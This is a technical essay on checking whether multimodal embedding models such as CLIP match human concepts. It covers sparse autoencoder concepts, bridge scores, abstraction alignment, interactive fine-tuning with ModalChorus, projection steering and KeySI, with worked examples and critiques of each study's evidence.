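### Concepts for images and concepts for text

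For each learned concept, Papadimitriou and colleagues computed a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score of 1 means that only images activate the concept, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both activate it equally. In all four models, the most common scores were close to 0 or 1, and almost all the activation came from single-modality concepts.

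Yet when the researchers used each of these directions to classify inputs as images or text, a substantial number did little better than chance. The cut-off in step 2 explains how this can happen. Suppose photographs typically score 0.50 on a direction and texts 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.45, mostly photographs will activate the concept, even though the direction itself has little to do with modality.

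### The bridge score and the banana example

If images and text activate different concepts, a user needs some way to find out which image concepts correspond to which text concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for this:

Bᵢⱼ = average of (zᵢ × zⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of concept i on an image, zⱼ is the activation of concept j on that image's caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the two directions. The average runs over all matching pairs of image and caption. The score is high only if the concepts are often active on matching pairs and their directions are similar.

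In the second toy dictionary, suppose half the pairs show herons and half show ducks. The heron-photograph and heron-word concepts both have an activation of 1 on the same half of the pairs. Their directions have a cosine of 0.28, so their bridge score is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The heron-photograph and duck-word concepts are never active on the same pair, so their score is 0.

The score also depends on how common a concept is. If only 1 per cent of the pairs showed herons, the same link would score 0.0028. Ranking all the links in a dictionary would therefore push rare species to the bottom. Very common concepts would rank too high, because they are active alongside nearly everything. It is better to compare the possible partners of one concept.

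VLM-Explore, the researchers' online demo, plots each model's learned concepts on a UMAP map. The size of a point shows how much the model's embeddings use the concept, and its colour shows the modality score. Clicking a concept shows the COCO items that activate it most and draws lines to the concepts with the highest bridge scores.

On the map of CLIP's concepts, lines connect the text concept "banana" to distant image concepts, such as bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. Someone relying on distance would conclude that "banana" had no image counterpart. The bridge score captures the link because it uses activations and cosines from the original space. A plain list of the highest scores would show the link just as well as the lines do.

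### Do images and text share concepts?

Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how CLIP and similar models link images to text. (Thomas Fel worked on both studies.) They argue that an ordinary autoencoder can split a shared concept into an image version and a text version, as in the second toy dictionary. To discourage this, they add a small reward in training when an image and its caption have similar activations. The activations of the heron photograph and the word "heron" have a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the first dictionary and 0 with the second, so the first dictionary earns the larger reward.

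They trained autoencoders with and without this reward on a million embeddings from each of six models. With the reward, most learned concepts were active on both images and text, while a few very active ones responded to only one modality, much like "photograph" and "text" in the first toy dictionary. The reward reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. For the smaller CLIP model, the share of variance explained fell from 86 to 84 per cent.

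A reward for shared concepts might create them where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts. When the two modalities had no concepts in common, autoencoders trained with and without the reward recovered the true concepts about equally well, scoring 0.81 and 0.83. So the reward didn't create false shared concepts in this test. When the modalities did share concepts, the reward raised the score from 0.29 to 0.52, which is still only a moderate match to the true concepts.

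On real embeddings, the answer depends heavily on the settings. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how much of the match between images and captions comes from shared concepts, then divided that by how much comes from single-modality concepts. The table gives this ratio for the smaller CLIP model. The types differ mainly in how they choose which directions stay active.

| Type of autoencoder | 4,096 concepts, about 20 active | 32,768 concepts, about 50 active |
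|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the reward | 4.23 | 2.69 |

With BatchTopK, the type of autoencoder that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, shared and single-modality concepts contribute about equally in the small dictionary, but shared ones dominate in the large one. In the large dictionary, BatchTopK without the reward matches the version with it. Reward weights below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and weights above 0.001 produced useless concepts that were active on every item. Whether CLIP appears to have separate concepts for images and text therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

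Removing concepts is a stronger test of what they contribute. As described earlier, deleting the single-modality concepts closed the modality gap. This did little harm to performance in five of the six models, where recall fell by at most 0.021. In the smaller CLIP model, recall fell by 0.125, so some of the concepts that looked specific to one modality still helped match images with captions.

### Shared directions in audio and text

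Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, studied the same question without an autoencoder for CLAP models, which embed sound and text. They subtract the average text embedding from each text embedding and do the same for audio. They then find one direction for text and one for audio along which matching pairs have the highest possible covariance, so a caption far along its direction tends to have a sound far along the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds this pair of directions, then the next best pair at right angles to the first, and so on. For 19,195 pairs of sounds and captions, it took less than 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor, and unlike an autoencoder, it doesn't depend on a random start.

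Only about the first 100 of the 1,024 pairs of directions carried much shared information. Searching for sounds by text worked as well with these 100 as with all 1,024 (mean average precision of 27.6 against 27.0 on the Clotho dataset). When the directions came from Clotho but the sounds from another dataset, AudioCaps, precision was slightly lower than with the full embeddings (40.9 against 42.3).

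The other 924 directions still contained a lot of variation. To test whether it was useful, Zhu and colleagues trained a program to write captions from text embeddings, then gave it audio embeddings instead. The program scored 27.5 on a standard measure of caption quality with the first 100 directions, 6.9 with the other 924, and 3.9 with no information about the sound. The other 924 directions therefore held little the program could use to describe a sound.

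This result is consistent with Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that shared concepts account for most of the matching. The counts aren't comparable, though, because an autoencoder can learn thousands of overlapping concepts, while this method can find at most 1,024 directions, all at right angles within each modality. Both studies use matching pairs to find what the modalities share, so neither shows what an analyst would find in the embeddings without knowing the pairs.

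### Names are guesses

Zhu and colleagues label their directions by reading the captions that lie farthest along them, and they title the column of labels "Possible Semantics". They label the first direction "Traffic+Bird" because its top captions describe birdsong near a busy road. The model might entangle the two sounds, or the recordings might often contain both. Requiring the directions to be at right angles could also have forced two concepts into one direction. Another direction, labelled "Coin/Percussion", has the same ambiguity.

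Names for autoencoder concepts also come from top examples, so they are subject to the errors people make when they explain galleries. They can be checked the same way, by testing them on images that separate the object from its usual background. If a concept named "heron" is active on ducks in reeds but not on herons on grass, the name is wrong.

Before treating a learned concept as evidence of a mismatch, the birdwatcher can also train several autoencoders with different seeds and sizes and check that a similar direction appears in most of them. The same check matters for the concept frustration score, which takes its unnamed directions from an autoencoder's dictionary.

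### Laying a human hierarchy over the model's output

Abstraction alignment avoids the naming problem by starting with concepts that already have names. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) represents human knowledge as a hierarchy in which specific concepts belong to broader ones, such as "heron" under "wading birds". For each item, the model assigns a probability to every specific concept. Each broader concept then gets the sum of the probabilities of the specific concepts below it.

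Suppose a small hierarchy puts herons and egrets under wading birds, and mallards and teals under ducks. A classifier produces these probabilities for two photographs of herons:

| | Heron | Egret | Mallard | Teal | Wading birds | Ducks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second photograph | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The classifier labels both photographs correctly with the same confidence, but its two most probable labels are both wading birds for the first photograph, and a heron and a duck for the second.

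**Abstraction match** measures how much of the uncertainty disappears at the broader level. Uncertainty here is the entropy, H = −Σ v log₂ v, summed over the values v at one level. Both photographs have an entropy of 1.30 at the species level. At the broader level, it falls to 0.47 for the first photograph and 0.88 for the second. The match is the drop in entropy, which is 0.83 for the first (64 per cent of the original) and 0.41 for the second (32 per cent). A collection's score is the average over its items.

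Merging classes cannot raise the entropy, so even a meaningless hierarchy gets a positive score. If the groups were "heron and mallard" and "egret and teal", the first photograph would still have a match of 32 per cent. Shuffling the species among the groups many times shows what score to expect by chance.

**Concept co-confusion** measures how often the model divides its probability between two concepts. It adds up the entropy of the two probabilities over all items, then divides by the total that would result if every item were split 0.5 and 0.5. For herons and mallards, the two photographs contribute 0.77 and 0.96, which gives a score of 0.87. As printed, the formula also gives herons and teals a score of 0.44, although the classifier assigned teals zero probability. Scaling each pair of values to add up to 1 would fix this but would make two values of 0.001 count as complete confusion.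 The probabilities behind a high score are therefore worth checking.

**Subgraph preference** compares two parts of the hierarchy by measuring the share of items for which the highest value in one part exceeds the highest value in the other. For wading birds over ducks it is 100 per cent here, because 0.6 is higher than both 0.1 and 0.3.

### What the case studies found

Boggust and colleagues first examined an image classifier with 67.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories. The classifier was confident in one class, or at least in one category, in nearly half of its decisions, which included only 18 per cent of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of all decisions, it spread its probability across at least four unrelated concepts, and these decisions included half of its mistakes. Most errors were therefore not harmless confusions between similar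 classes. The results varied by category, though. For photographs of people, 74 per cent of the uncertainty disappeared when the classes were grouped together as "people".

The second study tested five older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on sentences with a missing word, such as a person's occupation. The existing benchmark compared one specific answer with one general answer, and the larger BERT model preferred the specific one in 42 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Boggust and colleagues instead used WordNet, a large hierarchy of English words, to compare all the suitable specific words with all the more general ones. The preference for specific answers rose to between 82 and nearly 100 per cent.

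Subgraph preference compares only the highest value on each side, so the result depends on which words the hierarchy contains. A longer list is more likely to contain a high-scoring word, and abstract terms that people rarely write in such sentences are unlikely to score highest. The same caution applies to the finding that this model preferred a correct occupation at any level to a wrong one in only 1 per cent of cases, because a few correct words were compared with all the other occupations in a hierarchy of more than 1,500 concepts.

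Three language-model researchers explored the results in an interactive display. One was surprised to find high co-confusion between "lawyer" and "painter", which suggested a problem in the training data. They also noticed that the model gave some probability to "professional" in all 4,994 sentences about occupations.

The third study examined a dataset instead of a model. Four specialists in medical coding compared the diagnosis codes on 3,372 hospital records with ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. They found too many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, and few for pregnancy and childbirth. A model trained on these records could learn to assign vague codes where doctors had enough information for precise ones.

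Only seven specialists took part in the last two studies, and the researchers did not compare the method with any alternative. The studies show that specialists can use the method to find plausible problems, but not that they find more problems or find them faster than with other tools.

### Decisions are not embeddings

Abstraction alignment uses a model's output as a stand-in for its internal representation, but the two can differ. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 for every heron, the method has no uncertainty to analyse and can't show whether the classifier's embeddings place herons closer to egrets or to mallards.

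With CLIP, the probabilities also depend on the scale used to compute them from cosines. Suppose herons, egrets and mallards are the only classes, and a photograph has cosines of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.25 with their names. With the same embeddings, grouping herons with egrets removes 79 per cent of the uncertainty at a scale of 100, but only 47 per cent at CLIP's starting scale of about 14.

To test the embeddings themselves, the birdwatcher can keep the hierarchy but replace the probabilities with cosine similarities between photographs. If the average similarity between herons and egrets is no higher than between herons and mallards, the embeddings don't follow the hierarchy, even if the classifier is accurate.

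### When the hierarchy is wrong

A poor score can also mean that the hierarchy doesn't suit the task. For one test image, the classifier divided its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks in a different category from the other two because sharks are fish. The three animals look much alike at 32 by 32 pixels, so a hierarchy based on appearance would have treated this confusion as reasonable. CIFAR-100 also requires exactly five classes in each category, so it splits vehicles into two categories on no clear principle.

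Hierarchies can also be incomplete or out of date. WordNet omits many towns, so it doesn't cover every answer to a question about location. The medical specialists traced some of the vague codes to ICD-9 itself. Its successor, ICD-10, introduced more specific ones. Membership can also be a matter of degree. A strict hierarchy may count a wolf and a schnauzer equally as dogs, though few people would.

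The birdwatcher also has to choose between a hierarchy based on ancestry and one based on appearance. Herons and cranes look similar but aren't closely related, so a model that confuses them will score badly on the first and well on the second. The birdwatcher should record the choice in the note that states the concept, before anyone computes a score.

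## From a suspected mismatch to a corrected model

If a mismatch remains after checks on the labels, the wording and the original embedding space, the birdwatcher may want to correct the model. *ModalChorus* lets the user drag points on its map or along an axis, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to match the new positions. The paper follows four examples from the first view to the corrected model.

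### A frog among the birds

The first example treats CIFAR-10 as unlabelled. The user picks six classes that CLIP might confuse: airplanes, automobiles, trucks, ships, birds and frogs. The map shows the 50 images closest to each class name. The bird and frog groups lie close together, and a frog image that the user has selected in the axis view sits at the edge of the bird group. A gallery of similar images suggests that CLIP made this error because some of the birds and frogs share colours and outlines. The user drags the point to the frog group, and the system fine-tunes CLIP on this single correction.

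On a batch of 10,000 images, accuracy for frogs rose from 32.8 to 45.2 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 69.3 to 70.7 per cent. If a tenth of the images are frogs, CLIP classified about 124 more frogs correctly out of a total gain of 138 images, so the other nine classes together gained only about 14. Accuracy could have fallen in some of those classes, especially birds, because a model that labels more images "frog" may mislabel some birds that way. The main paper gives no separate accuracy for any class except frogs.

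It also doesn't report what happens when someone corrects a frog picked at random. If that raised accuracy just as much, finding this particular frog on the map would have added nothing. Another useful comparison is rewording the class name, which needs no training. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting the class names into a template, about as much as the overall gain here.

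### Bears without people

The second example searches more than 110,000 COCO photographs for "person" and for "person and bear". The user maps the top 50 results for each query together with the query texts. The "person" results are spread out, but many of the "person and bear" results form a dense cluster beside the query. Hovering over the points shows many similar photographs of bears in the wild, with no people in them. The user then adds the results for "bear", which overlap with those for "person and bear".

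Next, the user draws a loop around the wrong photographs and picks some correct ones as a second group. The two groups lie close together on a concept axis. The user drags the group of wrong photographs away, and the system fine-tunes CLIP and re-ranks the original top 500 results within a few seconds.

| Results counted | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Top 20 | 10 | 12 |
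| Top 30 | 13 | 16 |
| Top 40 | 16 | 21 |
| Top 50 | 20 | 26 |

Accuracy in the top 50 rose from 40 to 52 per cent, or from 20 correct photographs to 26. But the 500 re-ranked photographs include the ones the user had just selected, so CLIP may have learned little beyond those. Suppose training only pushed 15 of the selected wrong photographs out of the top 50, and the next 15 in the ranking replaced them. Four of the ten photographs originally in positions 41 to 50 were correct. At that rate, six of the 15 replacements would be correct, which would account for the whole gain.

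A fairer test would remove the selected photographs, search the whole collection again and try other pairs, such as "person and horse". COCO's object labels would make the results easy to score. The search for "bear" also needs retesting, because the correction pushed photographs of bears away from a query that contains that word.

### Monet's bridges

The other two examples use Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one, the name of the character Rem produced images with the wrong hair colour. The user uploaded 20 correct pictures and dragged the name towards them on the map, and the retrained model generated images of her with short blue hair.

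In the other, the user generates 50 images for "waterlily pond by Monet" and 50 for "waterlily pond by Van Gogh", with the same random seeds. The system's automatic captions include an unexpected concept, "bridge". On the map, the Monet images form a dense cluster near that word, while the Van Gogh images are more scattered. Nearly all the Monet images have a similar composition that includes a bridge. The pattern is clearest on a pair of linked axes, where the images that score high on "Monet" also score high on "bridge".

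To correct this, the user needs examples of what the prompt should produce. The system generates candidates from a weighted sum of the text embeddings of different parts of the prompt, so the user can reduce the influence of the part that brings in bridges. The user keeps the good ones and drags the original Monet group towards them. The retrained model then draws ponds both with and without bridges, though *ModalChorus* doesn't report how many of each.

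Monet painted the footbridge over his lily pond many times, so the model's association is partly accurate. It is a mismatch only for a user who wants Monet's style without the bridge, which is a good reason to write down the concept first. The axes don't show whether the association arises in CLIP's embedding of the prompt or in the part of Stable Diffusion that draws the picture. Comparing each prompt's cosine similarity to the text "bridge" would help to tell these apart. If the Monet prompt is no closer to "bridge" than the Van Gogh prompt is, the association more likely arises in the part that draws the picture.

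### From a drag to a training objective

A drag specifies which items should be closer together or farther apart. For a single point, the goal of training is that

average distance to the correct group < average distance to every other group

with distances measured in the embedding space. When the user drags one group towards or away from another, the condition compares average distances between groups in the same way. How far the user drags the point doesn't appear in either condition.

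For classification and search, *ModalChorus* works towards this goal with a triplet loss. Each triplet has an anchor (such as the misplaced frog), a positive example that should be near it (another frog) and a negative example that should be farther away (a bird). In its usual form, the loss is

loss = max(0, distance to positive − distance to negative + margin)

If the frog is 0.9 from the other frog and 0.7 from the bird, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.4. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss. Once the frog is 0.7 from the other frog and 0.9 from the bird, the loss is 0 and this triplet has no further effect.

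The same weights produce the embedding of every image, so changing them to correct one frog also moves the embeddings of all the other images. That is why a single correction could fix more than a hundred other frogs and could also damage classes nobody was checking.

For Stable Diffusion, the system uses low-rank adaptation, which limits how much of the model training can change. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

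new weights = W + BA

A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If B is 768 by 4 and A is 4 by 768, training adjusts only 6,144 weights, about 1 per cent as many. The usual objective trains the generator to reproduce the example pictures when given the prompt. Training this way takes a few minutes, compared with a few seconds for the triplet loss.

### What each view contributed

| Example | Map | Images and galleries | Concept axis |
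|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | The bird and frog groups are close, with one image at the edge of the birds | The image shows a frog, and some birds look similar | The user selects the image here |
| "Person and bear" | A dense cluster lies beside the query | Many photographs in the cluster show only bears | The wrong and correct photographs lie close together |
| "Waterlily pond by Monet" | The images cluster near the word "bridge" | Nearly every image contains a bridge | High "Monet" scores go with high "bridge" scores |

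In each example, the user found where to look from the map but had to open the images to see what was wrong. Simpler methods might have worked as well. Sorting the CIFAR-10 images by the gap between their two highest cosines would bring borderline cases to the top. For "person and bear", 30 of the 50 results were wrong, so the problem would be obvious in a plain grid. The word "bridge" had already appeared in automatic captions before the user saw it on the map.

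The main paper has no user study, so it doesn't show whether people find mismatches faster or more reliably with the map. The researchers also chose the examples and don't report any failed attempts. Their results do show that a few corrections can improve CLIP on the problem those corrections target. Both models are old (CLIP dates from 2021 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022), and newer ones may respond differently.

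### Changing the picture instead of the model

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 also let users rearrange a map to suit their concepts, but most of them leave the model as it was. Researchers call this steering. Users can tell steering from retraining by embedding a new photograph before and after the change, because its embedding will differ only if the encoder was retrained. Steering also doesn't change the results of any search engine that uses the model.

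The most direct approach changes only the layout. *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (2026) adds a penalty to the projection's own objective so that the horizontal axis follows a chosen label. For two items that aren't near neighbours, the penalty is

(difference in horizontal position − difference in label)²

with both differences in standardized units. If two photographs differ by 1 unit in the amount of water they show but by only 0.2 in horizontal position, the penalty is 0.64. The paper demonstrates this on small pictures of clothing, which it arranges from head to toe. With a strong enough penalty, the horizontal axis would follow the label even if the embeddings contained no information about it.

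Other methods change copies of the embeddings and then project the copies. Raval, Dunnell and Lippman (2026), in *Latent manipulator*, derive a concept's direction from contrasting examples, then strengthen or weaken that concept in the embeddings. They tried it on a collection of research papers and on literary text, as case studies. A simple way to do this, for an embedding x and a direction v of length 1, is

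new x = x + β(x · v)v

where β = −1 removes the concept and β = 1 doubles it. This can help to investigate a model. If the herons come together when the birdwatcher removes the "water" direction, their embeddings probably did contain the species, with the background obscuring it.

A third group of methods adds information from another model. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2025), in *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping*, let users steer maps of images or text with written prompts, which a multimodal language model uses to classify the items. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, start from examples instead of a list of categories:

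1. The user selects a few documents and sorts them into groups.
2. A language model describes what each group has in common, including what belongs in it and what doesn't.
3. The language model compares every other document with these descriptions. If one fits, it writes a short text on how the document matches the group. If none clearly fits, it leaves the document alone.
4. The program embeds these short texts and blends them with the documents' own embeddings, then draws a new map.

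The blend is

new embedding = (1 − α) × document embedding + α × embedding of the added text

so α sets the strength of the steering. In a case study, the researchers used this to arrange the same 120 product reviews first by type of product and then by whether the reviewer was satisfied.

They also tested it on 112 research papers in four groups, with a simulated user who picked five examples from each. The table gives averages over five UMAP maps. (The paper itself reports silhouette scores at twice this scale.)

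| α | Silhouette score of the groups | Neighbours on the map from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 64% |

As a control, the researchers replaced the language model's texts with random passages of the same length from the same document. Every version of this control made the scores worse, so the improvement came from the information about the groups in the added texts. But at α = 1, where the silhouette score is highest, the map uses none of the documents' original embeddings. The scores measure how well the map matches the groups the user wanted, which is the purpose of the method, but not how well the embedding model separates those groups.

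### One language-model call for the whole collection

Calling a language model for every document gets expensive. *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one call, to write descriptions of all the groups. For each group, the program averages the embeddings of the user's examples and combines that average with the embedding of the group's description to form a prototype. It then pulls each item towards the prototype it matches best, or towards several if they match almost equally well. Closer matches move more, and items that match none of the prototypes stay where they are.

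In a test on 5,000 articles about COVID-19, again with simulated users, this method cost 2.5 cents per run, compared with $32.35 for the earlier one. The two methods' maps separated the four topics about equally well. However, the share of neighbours on the same topic rose by only 2 percentage points from 78 per cent, compared with 7 points for the earlier method. Pulling all the items in a group towards one point separates the groups but removes some of the differences within them.

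### How steering hides a mismatch

Suppose a model barely distinguishes a heron at (0.8, 0.6) from a duck at (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.96 between them. The birdwatcher groups some herons and some ducks, and the prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each photograph moves halfway to its own prototype, the heron is at (0.9, 0.3), the duck is at (0.3, 0.9), and their cosine falls to 0.60. (In the experiment on COVID-19 articles, the average step was about half.) The new map will show a much wider gap between herons and ducks, but the model's embeddings of the two photographs will still have a cosine of 0.96.

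The same thing could happen with real photographs. Liu and colleagues applied their method to CLIP embeddings of 2,583 photographs of people doing 12 activities. On the ordinary map, "waving hands" and "brushing teeth" overlapped heavily, which is a reason to check whether CLIP confuses them. On the steered map they formed separate regions, although CLIP had not changed, so anyone who saw only that map would have no reason to check.

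Steering can also create errors. Only 70 per cent of the photographs that weren't examples best matched the right prototype, and many of the rest will have moved towards the wrong group. A photograph of someone waving that appears among the people brushing their teeth may therefore be farther from its true group on the steered map than its CLIP embedding would justify.

In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the original embedding is only part of what makes a map useful. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Explaining and Steering Embedding Projections for Visual Analytics* (2026), similarly treats maps as workspaces that analysts can reshape. This makes sense for someone who is sorting product reviews and doesn't care how the model embeds them. For someone inspecting the model, *ModalChorus* gives better advice. It recommends against drawing two classes apart for display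 when they are close in the embedding space.

The more closely a map follows the user's concepts, the less it can show where the model's embeddings differ from them. Anyone who steers a map while looking for mismatches should keep the original map beside it, label the steered map with the steering strength, and compute all neighbours and cosine similarities from the unchanged embeddings.

### Changing a text model with keywords

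*KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) changes the model itself by fine-tuning a text encoder. Users state their concepts by grouping keywords instead of dragging documents. To separate articles on smoking from articles on cancer, a user might put "nicotine" and "smoker" in one group and "tumour" and "chemotherapy" in another. A third group holds words for topics to exclude.

The system finds the documents that contain each group's keywords, but some will be off-topic. A search for "baseball" can return a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. The system therefore averages the embeddings for each group and compares every document with these averages. It may discard a document as ambiguous if it is almost equally close to two groups, such as a cosine similarity of 0.62 with sports and 0.60 with computers. It uses the remaining documents as labelled examples, first with a triplet loss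 that separates the groups and then with a second loss that pulls each group together.

Zhu and colleagues measured the results in the original embedding space, so the projection can't have caused the improvement. For five pairs of topics, silhouette scores rose from 0.05–0.18 to 0.48–0.97. A document's ten nearest neighbours also shared its topic more often. Most of the test documents were not training examples, although they came from the same collections.

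The highest score, 0.97, was for smoking and cancer in a collection of 62 articles. At that score, articles on the same topic are typically only about 3 per cent as far apart as articles on different topics. The model separates the two topics very well, but it may have lost much of its ability to tell one article on smoking from another, so the score may be too high for some uses. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how the tuning affects later tasks such as search.

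Their user study compared keywords with DeepSI, an earlier system in which users drag documents on a map. All eight participants stated two concepts with keywords within the ten-minute limit, taking 3.35 minutes on average. With DeepSI, two participants did not finish, and the average time was 7.30 minutes. Everyone preferred keywords overall, but five thought that dragging documents helped them understand the topics better. The comparison measured the effort of stating a concept, not the quality of the resulting models.

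In a second task, participants could correct the system's choice of documents after the first round of training. They often picked points that looked isolated on the t-SNE map, but t-SNE can place true outliers among other points, so these weren't necessarily the most unusual documents. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that projection errors may influence what users decide to correct. In a system that retrains the model on those corrections, the errors can also affect the embeddings, so it is worth checking a document's neighbours in the original space before correcting it.

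### A record for each finding

To judge a correction, the birdwatcher needs photographs that they didn't use to find or fix the mismatch. They need to set these aside before drawing the first map, and avoid splitting near-identical shots from the same burst between the two sets. Photographs from a different lake would be an even better test.

The table shows a record for an invented example. A heron passes if at least half of its ten nearest neighbours are herons.

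| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept, written before the first map | Herons should be nearest to other herons, whatever the background |
| Measurement in the original space | 20 of 50 herons fail, and most of their neighbours are ducks on similar water |
| Checks | Two people relabelled the photographs without seeing the old labels, and other examples of herons on the same water gave similar results |
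| Correction | Model and version, the 12 photographs used, the loss, all settings and the number of attempts |
| Results on untouched photographs | Herons that pass: 38 of 60 before, 48 after. Ducks that pass by the same rule: 51 of 60 before, 49 after |
| Control | After the same training with 12 randomly chosen herons, 41 of 60 herons pass |

The control suggests that most of the improvement came from the choice of photographs, though repeating it with several random sets would give a firmer answer. The figures for ducks show whether the correction harmed a neighbouring concept. The birdwatcher has to embed all the untouched photographs again with the corrected model to get the "after" figures, because embeddings from the old and new versions aren't comparable.

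It also helps to record how many photographs improved and how many got worse. The rise from 38 to 48 could come from 14 herons that now pass and 4 that now fail. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The same rise could come from 20 that now pass and 10 that now fail, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 per cent of the time.

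The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If the birdwatcher tries ten corrections and uses the untouched photographs to pick the best one, they will need a new set of photographs to measure its effect.
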